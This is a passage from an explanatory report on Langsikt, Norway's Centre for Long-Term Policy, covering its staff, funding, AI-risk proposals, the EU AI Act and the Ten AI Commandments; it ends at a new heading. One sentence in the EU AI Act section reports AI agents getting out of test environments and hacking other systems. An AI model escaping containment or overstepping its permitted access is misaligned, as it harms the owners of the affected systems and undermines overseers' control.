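# Langsikt, Norway's Centre for Long-Term Policy, and its work on AI governance

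## What is Langsikt, who runs it and who pays for it?

Langsikt is a small think tank in Oslo that tries to get Norwegian politicians to plan further ahead. Its legal name is Senter for langsiktig politikk AS, or the Centre for Long-Term Policy in English. It works on subjects including artificial intelligence, development aid and the use of Norway's national wealth. It commissioned the Ten AI Commandments, a set of principles written by 15 experts. *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026), an interview from the Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE), presents the principles as a guide for policymakers.

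The founders set up Langsikt on 11 April 2023, and Norway's business register added it on 30 May, according to the register data in Webagent's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS*. It is a limited company (*aksjeselskap*, or AS), but its purpose clause bars it from paying dividends. Its stated purpose is to develop and promote political ideas for a better and safer future for present and future generations, and it is independent of political parties. The centre-left think tank Agenda is also a limited company, according to 21st's *TANKESMIEN AGENDA AS* (2025).

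Langsikt had nine employees in early 2026 and took in 5.8 million kroner in 2024. Agenda had 19 employees in 2025 and took in 8.2 million kroner in 2024. Both are small by Norwegian standards. On Think Tanks, which keeps a directory of think tanks, counted 30 in Norway in 2022. Their average age was 43 years, and about 44 percent had 46 or more staff. The count includes government institutes and university centres, which raise both figures.

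### Effective altruism, longtermism and future generations

Langsikt's managing director and chief of staff both come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Much of the movement's effort goes to global poverty, and some members have also adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

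The philosopher William MacAskill, who gave longtermism its name, reduces it to three premises: people who live in the future matter morally as much as people who live now, society currently favours the living, and we should act to correct this and help the long-run future go well. Many people would accept this minimal version. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves also defend a stronger version. It holds that so many people may live in the future that effects on the very long run can outweigh everything else in a decision, even after allowing for how uncertain those effects are.

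Policy for future generations is a broader idea. It covers laws and institutions that make governments give weight to the interests of the young and the unborn. People can support it without being longtermists. A voter may think it unfair for one generation to spend an entire oil fortune, or may want the pension system to be solvent in 2060, when many people now alive will depend on it. Someone who rejects the stronger longtermist claim because they doubt anyone can foresee effects a thousand years out can still want an ombudsperson for future generations.

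Longtermists who work on policy accept much of this. In *Objectives of longtermist policy making* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum article, five members of Effective Altruism Norway wrote that most political systems plan too little even for generations already alive. They added that people trying to have a practical influence on policy, themselves included, usually look 20 to 30 years ahead, whatever time spans philosophers discuss. So a Langsikt proposal that appeals to future generations is poor evidence of its author's moral philosophy, and a politician can adopt the proposal without adopting longtermism.

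### Two articles from 2021

That article and its sequel are the best record in writing of how Norwegian effective altruists thought before Langsikt existed. The first sorts longtermist policy into a pyramid with three levels. The bottom level is research into what a good future would be. The middle level is reforms that make political institutions able and willing to act for the long term. The top level is measures that change the future directly, by lowering the risk of catastrophe or by speeding up progress that benefits everyone. The article briefly mentions AI at this level, alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. For AI, it recommends technical research and better government strategy.

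Most of the argument concerns the middle layer. The five members argue that politicians know too little about the future and have little incentive to care about it, since elections come every few years and people not yet born cannot vote. Drawing on work by MacAskill and Tyler John, they list possible remedies: parliamentary committees for the future, assessments of how a law would affect later generations, longer election cycles, funds that save wealth for future generations, and Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes on behalf of their children.

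A commenter on the forum thought the middle layer was optional, because advocates can win good policies through ordinary lobbying and coalition building, and institutions that produce better short-run results will keep producing them for as long as they last. The commenter asked why reform should aim at longtermism in particular. The five replied that short-run and long-run results can conflict. For example, a government could boost the economy today by spending its pension funds, and many people would later be unable to retire. The example is sound, but it answers a stronger claim than the commenter had made. The commenter agreed that institutions should aim at long-term outcomes but still questioned whether this kind of reform is more important or more achievable than others, and the exchange didn't resolve that doubt.

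The second article, *Why scale is overrated* (2021), again by five members of Effective Altruism Norway, argues that the movement should extend its policy work, then concentrated in the United States and Britain, to small, well-governed countries. It uses the Nordics as its example because the five knew the region. Such a country can try out a policy and learn whether it works. If it does, advocates elsewhere can point to it, and the country's diplomats can promote it in international bodies. Policymakers are also easier to reach, because each member of parliament represents fewer people. The national parliaments of Norway, Denmark, Finland and Iceland have at most 200 seats, and a newcomer who knows a handful of policymakers or lobbyists may reach the rest through them. The article adds that a failure in a country that does not speak English would do less damage to the movement's reputation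 abroad.

The article's best figures on how policies spread come from a study of Indonesia, where 143 of 510 districts adopted smoke-free rules between 2004 and 2015. The odds of adoption were about twice as high in districts whose neighbours had already adopted them. Because the study concerns adjoining districts within one country, it lends rather little support to the hope that the United States or China will copy Norway.

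One reader made roughly that point in the comments, suggesting that the United States and China are more likely to copy their own states and provinces, and that some policies may work in the Nordics only because people there trust one another and their governments. The reader added that if the worry is how governments handle AI over the next decade or two, policies may spread between countries too slowly to help, and it matters more who works inside the executive branch of the large powers. The five compared policy trials to start-ups, which investors test cheaply before they put in serious money, so that failures cost little. They conceded that someone whose main concern is a specific and urgent problem may prefer a more direct route in the countries that matter most. AI has moved fast since 2021, so that concession matters more now than it did then. It means the case for AI policy work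 in Norway rests mainly on what Norway can do for itself and with its allies.

The second article also cited Norway's fiscal rule as proof that the country already has longtermist policy. The rule limits yearly spending from the sovereign wealth fund, and in 2017 all but one of the major parties backed cutting the limit from 4 to 3 percent. Another commenter objected that this looks like just good governance and requires no view about the value of the far future. The five answered that they only meant to show a starting point for such ideas. The critic seems right on this point, and the example shows how far policy for future generations can go without longtermist theory.

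### The people

The first article thanks Eirik Mofoss and Aksel Braanen Sterri for their feedback. Langsikt was founded two years later, and both now hold senior posts there. The acknowledgement shows that they knew the argument and took part in discussing it, but not that the article was Langsikt's founding plan.

Mofoss, an engineer by training, is managing director as of April 2026, when ANE published its interview. He co-founded the Norwegian effective altruism movement and gives away 20 percent of his income, according to Ljønes's *Eirik Mofoss named Young leader of the year in Norway*, which covers an award from the country's largest business newspaper. Outside Langsikt's AI work, he works on aid and philanthropy. Norway Summit's *Eirik Mofoss* announces his talk on how to get more good out of each krone of aid when budgets are shrinking.

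He also has a good deal of formal control. 21st's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS* (2026) lists him as chief executive, chair of the four-person board, and the largest of nine shareholders, with 20 percent. Shareholders cannot draw dividends, so the shares matter for their votes. A board chaired by the chief executive is a weaker check on management than one with a separate chair.

Funnelfeedr's *SENTER FOR LANGSIKTIG POLITIKK AS* listed Sterri, a philosopher, as Langsikt's *fagsjef* (head of professional work) in May 2026. The chief of staff, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as eirine, was previously executive director of Effective Altruism Norway and then chief of staff at Forethought, a research organisation with roots in the same movement. Jakob Graabak, a co-founder, has moved on to direct foresight work at the Centre for Future Generations, another think tank, but was still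 an affiliated senior adviser to Langsikt in 2025, according to Copenhagen Democracy Summit's *Jakob Graabak (Facilitator)*.

Tellef Raabe researched media business at the Norwegian School of Economics before becoming a senior adviser at Langsikt, responsible for AI and other emerging technologies (Raabe, 2025, *CV, Dr Tellef Solbakk Raabe*). Raabe's Cambridge doctorate examined the digital and financial transformation of newspapers and drew on 125 interviews with media executives. This background is in how technology changes an industry, which is not closely related to the technical study of AI risk.

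### The money

Langsikt's first large grant came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn finances projects that bear on humanity's long-term prospects. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has long paid for work on AI risk. The fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which covers the first round of 2023, lists $325,000 for Langsikt's general support. Effektiv Altruisme Norge received the money on Langsikt's behalf, probably because Langsikt had been a company for only weeks or months. The same list has $1,098,000 for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and $1,733,000 for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and meeting places for people who worry about AI. A further $199,000 for Langsikt followed in 2024.

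*Langsikt Norwegian Aid Policy Work* announces another $484,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. This grant is for work on Norwegian aid policy, which is unrelated to AI. The three grants total just over $1 million, nearly half of it for the aid policy work.

Langsikt's yearly accounts give totals but don't name donors, so they allow only a rough comparison between these grants and its budget. The 2023 grant was worth about 3.4 million kroner, but the company booked 2.3 million in income that year, so some of the money presumably went into later years' accounts. In 2024, costs of 5.9 million slightly exceeded income, and the company lost 77,000 kroner. It had short-term debt of 10.8 million and current assets of 11.1 million. Because Langsikt relies on grants, the debt more likely reflects donors paying in advance than financial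 trouble, since accountants can record such money as a liability until the recipient does the work.

It is unclear how much of this income is Norwegian. If the share is small, Langsikt is unusual among Norwegian think tanks. On Think Tanks found that about 73 percent of them received funding from the national government and about 37 percent from foundations.

The grants are strong evidence of the social circle Langsikt belongs to, but much weaker evidence about its conclusions. Its early money came from a fund that spends heavily on AI risk, and passed through the national effective altruism association. But general support leaves the choice of topic to the recipient, and a funder may pick an organisation because the two already agree, in which case the money did not produce the opinion. Some funders do pay think tanks for advocacy. *Why scale is overrated* cites a 2014 agreement in which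 Norway's foreign ministry funded the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, and the center undertook to press American officials to double spending on an aid programme. Neither funder's public description of its Langsikt grant contains a term of that kind. Langsikt may still face a softer pressure, since an organisation with few large donors has reason to keep them content, and only a reading of its proposals could show whether it has given in to that pressure.

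### How a think tank reaches a ministry

A think tank has no vote or authority, so it supplies arguments to people who do. The most formal channel in Norway is the consultation response (*høringssvar* or *innspill*), a written submission that anyone may send to a ministry preparing a law or strategy. Langsikt sent the government one on the national digitalisation strategy on 30 November 2023. Reports allow more room for evidence and detailed proposals. Op-eds put an idea before voters and party members, and in private meetings an adviser can ask about objections and adjust the proposal to meet them. Langsikt has also worked with larger organisations. *The Citizens Assembly for Norways future recommendation report*, published by Citizens Assembly for Norway's Future, states that Langsikt was one of seven organisations behind the 2025 citizens' assembly, the Future Assembly.

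People already disagreed in 2021 about whether outsiders can add much by such means. A commenter on the second forum article argued that Nordic civil servants are capable and well funded, so advice from a small movement might just be noise. The reply was that even good planners lack expertise in some of the fields effective altruists study and don't have time to collect all the facts. Outsiders could supply those facts, and officials could judge them on their merits. That is a fair description of a think tank's job, and it explains why a think tank's influence is so hard to trace. A ministry may receive the same suggestion from a university, a trade union and a think tank in the same month. If the suggestion appears in a strategy a year later, nobody can tell from the resemblance alone which of them influenced it.

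## What has Langsikt said about AI risk and regulation?

Langsikt's 2023 submission on Norway's new national digitalisation strategy, *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi*, starts from the premise that AI models are becoming more powerful faster than anyone is learning to understand them. Langsikt wrote that developers know the training process well but have a poor grasp of the models it produces. Recent progress had come mainly from adding data and computing power, so each generation widened the gap between what developers could build and what they could explain. As a result, Langsikt wrote, nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do or reliably make a model behave as intended in new situations.

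Langsikt's evidence for this is now dated. The centre reproduced a Google illustration showing new abilities appearing as PaLM, a 2022 language model, increased in size. It also quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describing the prediction of GPT-5's abilities before training as a guessing game.

Earlier in 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a test counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. A model that improves steadily at each digit will score close to zero for a long time and then appear to leap. This argument weakens the PaLM illustration more than it weakens Langsikt's conclusion, because someone worried about a dangerous task wants to know when a model can complete all of it.

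Google has since replaced PaLM, and OpenAI has released GPT-5 (in August 2025) and later models. Researchers can now trace some of the computations inside large models. The premise is less dated than the evidence, because developers still find out much of what a new model can do by testing it after training.

### Misuse, accidents and structural harm

Langsikt's submission sorts the problems into three kinds. One is misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks, developing chemical or biological weapons, or watching and manipulating people. Langsikt cited a 2022 news story about an AI system that suggested 40,000 possible new chemical weapons in six hours, though someone would still have to make the substances. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security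 Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

Accidents happen when a system does something its makers did not intend. Langsikt's examples were critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons systems, where the speed of AI leaves people little time to intervene. Structural problems, which can arise without malicious intent or a malfunction, include systematic discrimination, economic upheaval, loss of trust in democracy, and races between states or companies that push everyone to take more risk.

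The division is useful because the remedies differ. Checking who buys access to a model may stop a criminal, but it won't stop a recruitment tool that works as designed from disadvantaging one group. The categories overlap, since election manipulation could go under misuse or structural harm. Concentration of power has no heading of its own, and Langsikt only touched on it through surveillance and race dynamics, whereas the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* names it among ten priority risks.

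Langsikt expected all these problems to grow as AI became more capable. It added in one sentence that many experts feared very serious consequences for humanity if highly capable systems arrived before anyone could make them safe. It cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent.

Some critics think this kind of concern distorts policy. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but argue that extreme positions on matters such as superintelligence undermine effective governance. They were writing about the wider debate, and their objection would do little to weaken the 2023 submission, because nearly every proposal in it would make sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy. Norwegian interest in the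 subject also extends beyond effective altruists. Teknologirådet, the public technology board, and NIM, the national human rights institution, have since written a joint report on scenarios for 2030 with superintelligence.

### What Langsikt asked the government to do

Several of Langsikt's proposals were meant to give the state more expertise. Langsikt wanted the Digitalisation Agency, which aspires to lead the world in digitalisation, to extend that ambition to AI and serve as a source of knowledge for the public sector. The stated goal was better and more user-friendly services. An official has been setting up the government's AI unit, KI Norge, at the agency, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*.

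Langsikt also wanted the Data Protection Authority to have a wider mandate and more expertise if it was to supervise algorithms, arguing that AI involves much more than privacy. A privacy regulator would have little authority over a faulty model that helps run a power grid if the model processed no personal data.

Langsikt called for an official inquiry into AI and security (an NOU, in which a government-appointed committee studies an issue and reports publicly). The National Security Authority's analyses focused on hostile actors, and the inquiry would also cover accidents, structural effects and scenarios for how AI might develop. Such inquiries often take a year or more, so AI would change while the committee worked. Langsikt also asked the government to strengthen cybersecurity and look for defensive uses of AI, such as spotting orders for dangerous DNA or detecting and labelling fake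 media. Elsewhere in Norway, Teknologirådet's *Generative artificial intelligence in Norway* similarly recommends guidelines for labelling AI-generated content.

The "AI billion" was a government promise of at least one billion kroner for AI research over five years. Langsikt wanted to direct it towards safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, arguing that technical safety work needs either public funding or laws that encourage it. It cited researchers who want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safe and ethical AI, but it did not propose a share for Norway. A third of the billion would have been about 330 million kroner. Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, a note from the Research Council's advisory group, warns that the billion alone can have only a limited effect but could set a direction for other research.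 That supports Langsikt's idea of using the money to steer the field, but it also means that safety had to compete with all the other proposed uses for a limited sum.

Langsikt considered most AI applications low-risk and did not want caution to block useful AI. It argued that Norway has unusually valuable health data, but that researchers and companies struggle to get access to it. It therefore proposed lower requirements for using health data in research and development. It also asked the government to consider a market in which people control their data and receive payment when others use it. Unused data was a wider problem. The Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas* cites a finding that only four in ten private companies used public data in 2023. But Langsikt did not specify which health data requirements it would relax, so it is hard to judge whether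 privacy would still be protected.

Langsikt thought that serious safety policy required international agreements because the most powerful models come from abroad. It described proposals for a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and for an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It recommended that Norway appoint a global AI ambassador, create an AI department in the foreign ministry's global security section, and prepare a clear position on AI safety for the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future. Part of its argument was that an ambassador is cheap and could learn a good deal from foreign experts. The submission gives no reason to think that the United States or China would listen.

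### What would happen if a hospital's AI failed?

Langsikt also proposed a register, public investigations and stricter liability. To see how these would work together, suppose a Norwegian hospital buys a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. A small firm built it by adapting a large American model and trained it mostly on records from foreign hospitals. The system ranks some elderly patients with blood poisoning too low because they have no fever and the training records contained few such cases. A busy nurse follows the ranking, and one of these patients dies after waiting four hours.

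Langsikt wanted a register of AI systems in sensitive areas such as health, critical infrastructure and finance, which it expected the EU to require anyway, and a register of accidents that AI may have caused. If a product failed at one hospital, the authorities could use the first register to find other hospitals using it and warn them the next morning. The accident register could reveal patterns, such as nine late diagnoses at five hospitals that would each look like bad luck on their own.

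All this depends on somebody noticing that the ranking played a part. Staff may never suspect it, because emergency patients wait too long for many reasons. A hospital that fears a lawsuit also has a motive to blame the death on a shortage of nurses. Langsikt did not say who would have to report an accident, how quickly, or who could read the entries.

Langsikt proposed investigating serious accidents on the model of Havarikommisjonen, the Norwegian authority that investigates transport accidents. It looks for causes and leaves guilt and liability to others, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. In this case, investigators could compare the rankings with patient records, find out what was missing from the training data, and ask why the nurse had no time to question the ranking on the screen.

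The investigators might still fail to explain the error. If Langsikt's premise is right, even the developer may be unable to say why the model ranked this patient so low, so nobody could be confident that an update had fixed the problem. The investigators would also need data from a foreign company that may not want to share it. Norway already had a separate investigation board for health care in 2023, so the government would have to decide which body took the lead.

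Langsikt asked the government to clarify which events developers are responsible for, so that courts could apply strict liability (*objektivt ansvar*). Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. This helps when outsiders cannot inspect the model, and it gives developers a reason to test more before they sell.

The family would still have to show that the ranking caused the death and know whom to sue, since the American developer, the firm that adapted the model and the hospital all played a part. Langsikt recognised this difficulty and suggested that the government consider dividing responsibility more specifically along the supply chain, but it did not propose how. Strict liability might change little for this family, because Norway's patient injury scheme already compensates people for failures in treatment, including faulty equipment, even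 if nobody is to blame. The rule would matter more for whether the state could recover the money from a developer.

The EU has since moved some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for damage caused by defective AI without proving negligence. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

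Langsikt wanted strict liability to cover misuse too, which is harder to justify because a developer can test for a known kind of error but cannot foresee everything a criminal will try. Langsikt's proposal to consider customer checks, which would require providers to know who their customers are, as banks do, would help here. Such checks can work when customers reach a model through a paid service, but they are of little use once anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

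### Does the EU AI Act miss the largest models?

Langsikt gave two reasons for not relying entirely on the EU. It cited concerns that the AI Act would not cover the largest models and that it did not distinguish clearly enough between people who use AI systems and people affected by them. The first concern was reasonable on 30 November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for such models. Negotiators did not reach a deal until 8 December.

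The worry as Langsikt stated it no longer holds, because the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

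The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission reportedly asked both companies how they contain their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Act does not apply to the strongest models when they are newest and their developers understand them least.

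The Act also sets duties to protect the people whom AI systems affect. Langsikt and EY's *Standard for tillitvekkende kunstig intelligens* (2024), a guide for Norwegian organisations, explains the main ones. Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights. Organisations must also arrange human oversight, inform the people concerned and tell the supplier about serious incidents. The Act classes emergency triage as high-risk, so these duties would apply to the invented hospital once they take effect. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

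Norway has to bring the Act into its own law, and the ministry took comments on a draft from 30 June to 30 September 2025. In *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), NIM welcomed the draft and ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud, called the law a major step forward but worried about how heavily it relies on companies to regulate and certify themselves. That reliance is a good reason to have someone other than the supplier investigate accidents.

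Tekna (2025), a union with 116,000 members in science and technology, came closest to Langsikt's 2023 position. It supported the Act but wanted Norway to use the freedom it has to strengthen the law in areas such as democracy and workers' rights. That freedom is limited because the Act is partly meant to give the whole European market the same rules. Norway has more freedom over research funding, accident investigations and diplomacy, which much of Langsikt's 2023 submission covers.

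### Advice for companies and a change of emphasis

At the end of the 2023 submission, Langsikt said it would soon publish a report on the challenges from AI. In June 2024 it published the guide with EY's Norwegian law firm. Jacob Wulff Wold, Aksel Braanen Sterri and Jakob Graabak contributed for Langsikt, and three lawyers for EY. Despite the word "standard" in its title, the guide is a voluntary manual for managers, lawyers and developers. It covers risks to their own organisation: breaking the law, acting unethically, going against the organisation's values, doing the job badly, and losing the basis of the business as technology changes.

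The tone is far more relaxed than in 2023. Langsikt and EY define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its harm. They tell organisations to handle risk responsibly, since it can't be eliminated, and usually advise against measures that cost more than the risk reduction is worth. They present trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage. EY has a commercial interest in that message because it sells legal advice to companies worried about AI, but the practical advice is sound. It would have helped the invented hospital, because it includes warnings that a model can go wrong when its training data come from a different population and that users may trust its output too much.

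A company's own cost-benefit analysis works well for errors of that kind. It is poorly suited to harms that no single company causes, such as a race between states, so the guide complements the 2023 proposals but could not replace them. The 2024 guide also asks companies to include AI's greenhouse gas emissions and its use of water and scarce materials in their sustainability reporting, a subject the submission left out. Sterri (2023) had examined these effects in a September 2023 talk, *Bærekraftig maskinlæring*, with a carbon tax among the possible responses.

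In 2023, Langsikt treated the foreign origin of the strongest models mainly as a reason for international safety agreements. By April 2026, when Eirik Mofoss spoke to ANE about the Ten AI Commandments, it also stressed that Norway was vulnerable because it depended on foreign models, software and infrastructure, even where these were cheap and efficient. Langsikt was also giving more attention to work. Mofoss said AI was already changing software engineering and law, once fairly safe professions, and was starting to automate entire workflows. He thought unions could not rely on resistance alone and should negotiate over how employers introduce AI, who shares in the gains and what support displaced workers get.

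Mofoss also preferred broad principles to detailed rules, which may be out of date almost as soon as politicians adopt them. Strict liability fits that view well, because it makes developers pay for harm and lets them work out how to prevent it. The register fits less well, because officials would have to keep revising the list of systems it covers.

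## What do the Ten AI Commandments propose?

The Ten AI Commandments (*De ti KI-bud*) are principles for how Norway should govern AI and data over the long term. Langsikt commissioned them from an expert group and had published them by April 2026. ANE says the group had 15 members but does not name them. The group wrote mainly for politicians and governments, but also for public agencies, businesses and unions.

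The full version includes 44 policy recommendations. The ten principles are much broader, because Mofoss expects detailed rules to become outdated. Mofoss wants the principles to change the questions a minister asks first, such as what Norway should build itself and what it can leave to others. They don't specify how much to spend on a programme.

### What would the state have to do?

The group's first commandment is that Norway should adapt its welfare systems, taxes and ownership structures so that the benefits of "transformative AI" reach people broadly. Taxes matter here because replacing workers with AI can reduce state revenue. Suppose an accounting firm replaces five employees, who each earn 700,000 kroner a year, with an American AI service that costs 500,000 kroner a year. The state loses about 500,000 kroner in employer contributions and nearly 900,000 in tax on the wages. The firm's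 profit rises by about 3.5 million, so the state gets back some 770,000 through the 22 percent company tax. This leaves the state roughly 600,000 kroner short, before it pays any unemployment benefit.

If the five soon find other work, the problem disappears. If thousands of firms do the same and new jobs are scarce, Norway has to tax something other than wages or own part of what replaces the workers. The published summary doesn't specify which taxes should change or who should own what, and parties are likely to disagree on both points.

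The tenth commandment addresses the same problem from the citizen's side. AI should give people a sense of purpose at work and in their free time, and support human judgement without replacing it. In practice, the state would have to teach people about AI from early education and throughout their working lives. Training helps people whose jobs change, but it does little for those whose skills no employer needs. Mofoss goes further in the interview and thinks society needs to work harder on how people find meaning and dignity outside traditional jobs: "If fewer people are part of the labour market, we shouldn't shame them." This is a notable departure from Norwegian welfare policy, which has long aimed to get as many people as possible into paid work.

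Two commandments concern the state's own work. One is that AI should make public services better and more efficient. The other is that the state should not only regulate AI but also actively help citizens and businesses that want to use it safely. For example, a small municipality that wants AI to sort building applications could get a tested contract and a legal answer from a national agency, and Norway's other 356 municipalities could reuse both. The risk is that a municipality may hesitate to report a mistake to an agency that could also fine it.

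The group also wants the state to prioritise AI infrastructure and to protect the whole chain from power production to the end user, with regard for climate and the environment. Another commandment asks for a competitive private sector with access to capital, and for foreign investment that brings expertise, local value and jobs. Both commandments bear on data centres. Lars Erik Finholt (2026), a developer at the consultancy Bouvet, calculated in *Norge setter av 10 ganger mer kraft til datasentre enn vi trenger* that Norway is reserving ten times as much electricity for new data centres as it would need if its whole working population used AI, and asked what the country gets in return.

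The surplus is not a waste in itself. Norway has exported aluminium for a century, which is largely a way of exporting electricity, and it could export computing too. But a finished data centre employs rather few people, unlike an aluminium plant. A government that took the industry commandment seriously would attach conditions to a grid connection, such as computing time for Norwegian researchers, and accept that some investors would go to Sweden as a result.

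The remaining domestic commandments cover data, research and what the group calls digital infrastructure, which mostly means AI models. The state should spend more on collecting and sharing selected datasets, and develop an economic model that makes the data create value for Norwegian society. It should make models trained on Norwegian data available to everyone in Norway. It should also invest more in research and higher education, attract talent and build leading research communities. Norway already has six AI research centres and a supercomputer, Olivia, with 17 times the previous capacity, according to the Norwegian government's 2026 speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*.

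The foreign policy commandment calls for closer cooperation with neighbouring countries, the EU and global alliances, so that others take Norwegian interests and values into account. Mofoss wants the government to treat AI as a matter of foreign, security and industrial policy as well as digitalisation.

### The Ten Oil Commandments

The group took its format from the Ten Oil Commandments, a list that Norwegian politicians still cite. Parliament's industry committee drew up the list in June 1971, just as production was starting at Ekofisk, the North Sea field where an American company had struck oil in late 1969. The committee's chair, Rolf Hellem, a Labour politician and railway worker from Narvik, read virtually everything available about oil, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum. The committee also travelled to Britain, the United States and Canada with industry ministry officials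 to see how those countries handled oil.

The first oil commandment was national control of all activity on the Norwegian continental shelf. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, the ministry held central control at Statfjord, a large North Sea field, while a separate directorate regulated the industry and the state company Statoil looked after the state's commercial interests. Other commandments dealt with self-sufficiency in crude oil, new industry based on petroleum, and protection of nature and existing trades.

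Norway's Ten Oil Commandments barred companies from burning off usable gas except during short tests. Companies generally had to bring the petroleum ashore in Norway, even if another country was closer or cheaper. The state had to set up its own oil company, which it did in 1972.

The AI commandments rule out much less than the oil commandments did. Almost everyone wants better public services and stronger research, so a minister can endorse most of the ten without giving anything up, and broad agreement on them is worth less as a result. One exception is the demand that all Norwegians get access to models trained on Norwegian data, which would cost money and might annoy companies that want exclusive rights. The condition on foreign investment is another. The oil list also had some undemanding parts (the tenth commandment only noted that large discoveries could create new tasks for foreign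 policy), and the AI group left specifics to its 44 recommendations.

### How well does the comparison with oil hold?

Mofoss argues that Norway managed its oil relatively well because it established broad political agreement early, and that it should do the same for AI and data. This argument is about politics, so it could hold even if data is nothing like oil. Parties that agree before the money arrives have fewer interest groups to fight. A new government is also less likely to scrap a policy that its own parties helped write, which matters for investments that take ten years.

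The comparison is weaker as economics. Norway claimed its continental shelf in 1963, so any company that wanted the oil needed a Norwegian licence. The state could demand a share for Statoil and contracts for local suppliers, and later a tax rate of 78 percent, because the companies could not move the oil. The leading AI developers have their models, staff and most of their chips abroad. If Norway imposed similar terms, a developer could stop selling there, and Norwegian users would probably lose more than the developer.

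In the Computerworld commentary *Kan Oljefondet bygge Norges KI-fremtid?*, Haraldsen (2026) reads the oil history more hopefully. When politicians proposed landing petroleum in Norway, critics pointed out that nobody could lay or repair pipelines across the deep Norwegian Trench. Politicians set the goal anyway, and industry developed the technology to meet it. Haraldsen wants the sovereign wealth fund to do something similar for AI, through long-term investment in Norwegian research, infrastructure and education.

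The pipeline story is a good argument for a small country attempting things it can't yet do. But the companies had a strong reason to solve that problem, since the petroleum they wanted lay on Norway's continental shelf. Nothing comparable ties AI developers to Norway. Spending more of the fund at home could also overheat Norway's small economy, which is partly why the fund invests abroad. The fund already owns large stakes in foreign companies that build AI and AI chips. Norwegians therefore get some of the profit from foreign AI but have hardly any say over it, and they share the losses if prices collapse. Haraldsen estimates that the fund could lose up to 30 percent of its value if AI turns out to be a bubble.

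Norway controls some things that AI companies want, including electricity, building sites, public data and state purchasing. Hydropower may be a better precedent for these than oil. In the early twentieth century, Norway required private companies to get licences to develop large waterfalls. Norway got good terms without owning the turbine factories, as many licences required the owner to hand the plant to the state when the licence expired.

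The other big difference is that oil runs out. The Norwegian government (2026) cites projections in which oil and gas production falls by 64 percent towards 2050 and 75 percent towards 2060. Data can be reused, and *A good basis for AI*, part of the government's AI strategy, calls it a renewable resource that can gain value when people combine it with other data. So the best-known lesson of oil policy, to turn a temporary income into lasting savings, does not apply to data in any simple way. Oil left in the ground for 20 years is still there, but patient records left unused for that long become less useful because they describe treatments that hospitals may no longer offer.

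Sharing data can also have a downside. If a foreign company trains a model on Norwegian patient records, the hospitals still have the records, but Norway has given away something it could have bargained with. Norway can't easily get it back, because deleting the files, as a contract may require, doesn't remove what the model has learned from them. The group's call for an economic model for data is therefore one of its more important proposals, but also one of the hardest to carry out, since there is no market price for a national health register.

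### Can the Nordic countries still influence AI?

Mofoss told ANE that a single Nordic country probably can't build a laboratory at the global frontier, but that together the Nordics could still develop capable models, shared infrastructure and common standards. Mofoss is cautiously optimistic because the Nordics have high trust in institutions, strong governance and a tradition of tripartite cooperation, in which the state, employers and unions negotiate with one another.

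These advantages help more with the use of AI than with its development. If a bank wants to automate its customer service, Norwegian unions can negotiate over retraining and job losses through established channels, whoever made the model. High trust may also make people more willing to let the state use their data. But neither gives Norway much influence over the models that American and Chinese companies train.

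Cooperation on standards has a more practical attraction for Norway. Denmark, Sweden and Finland vote on EU law, while Norway adopts much of it without a vote, so a common Nordic position could give Norway some influence over those decisions. The idea has some political support. In a Nordic Council debate, the Nordic Green Left backed a Centre Group proposal to coordinate AI work in the region, and wanted public authorities to take control instead of leaving it to Silicon Valley. The council brings together members of the Nordic parliaments and can only make recommendations to governments, so support there does not commit them to a shared budget. Shared models would also be easier for some countries than for others. Norwegian, Danish and Swedish are similar enough for text in one to help a model with the other two, but Finnish is unrelated to them.

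### Should a ministry buy a foreign model?

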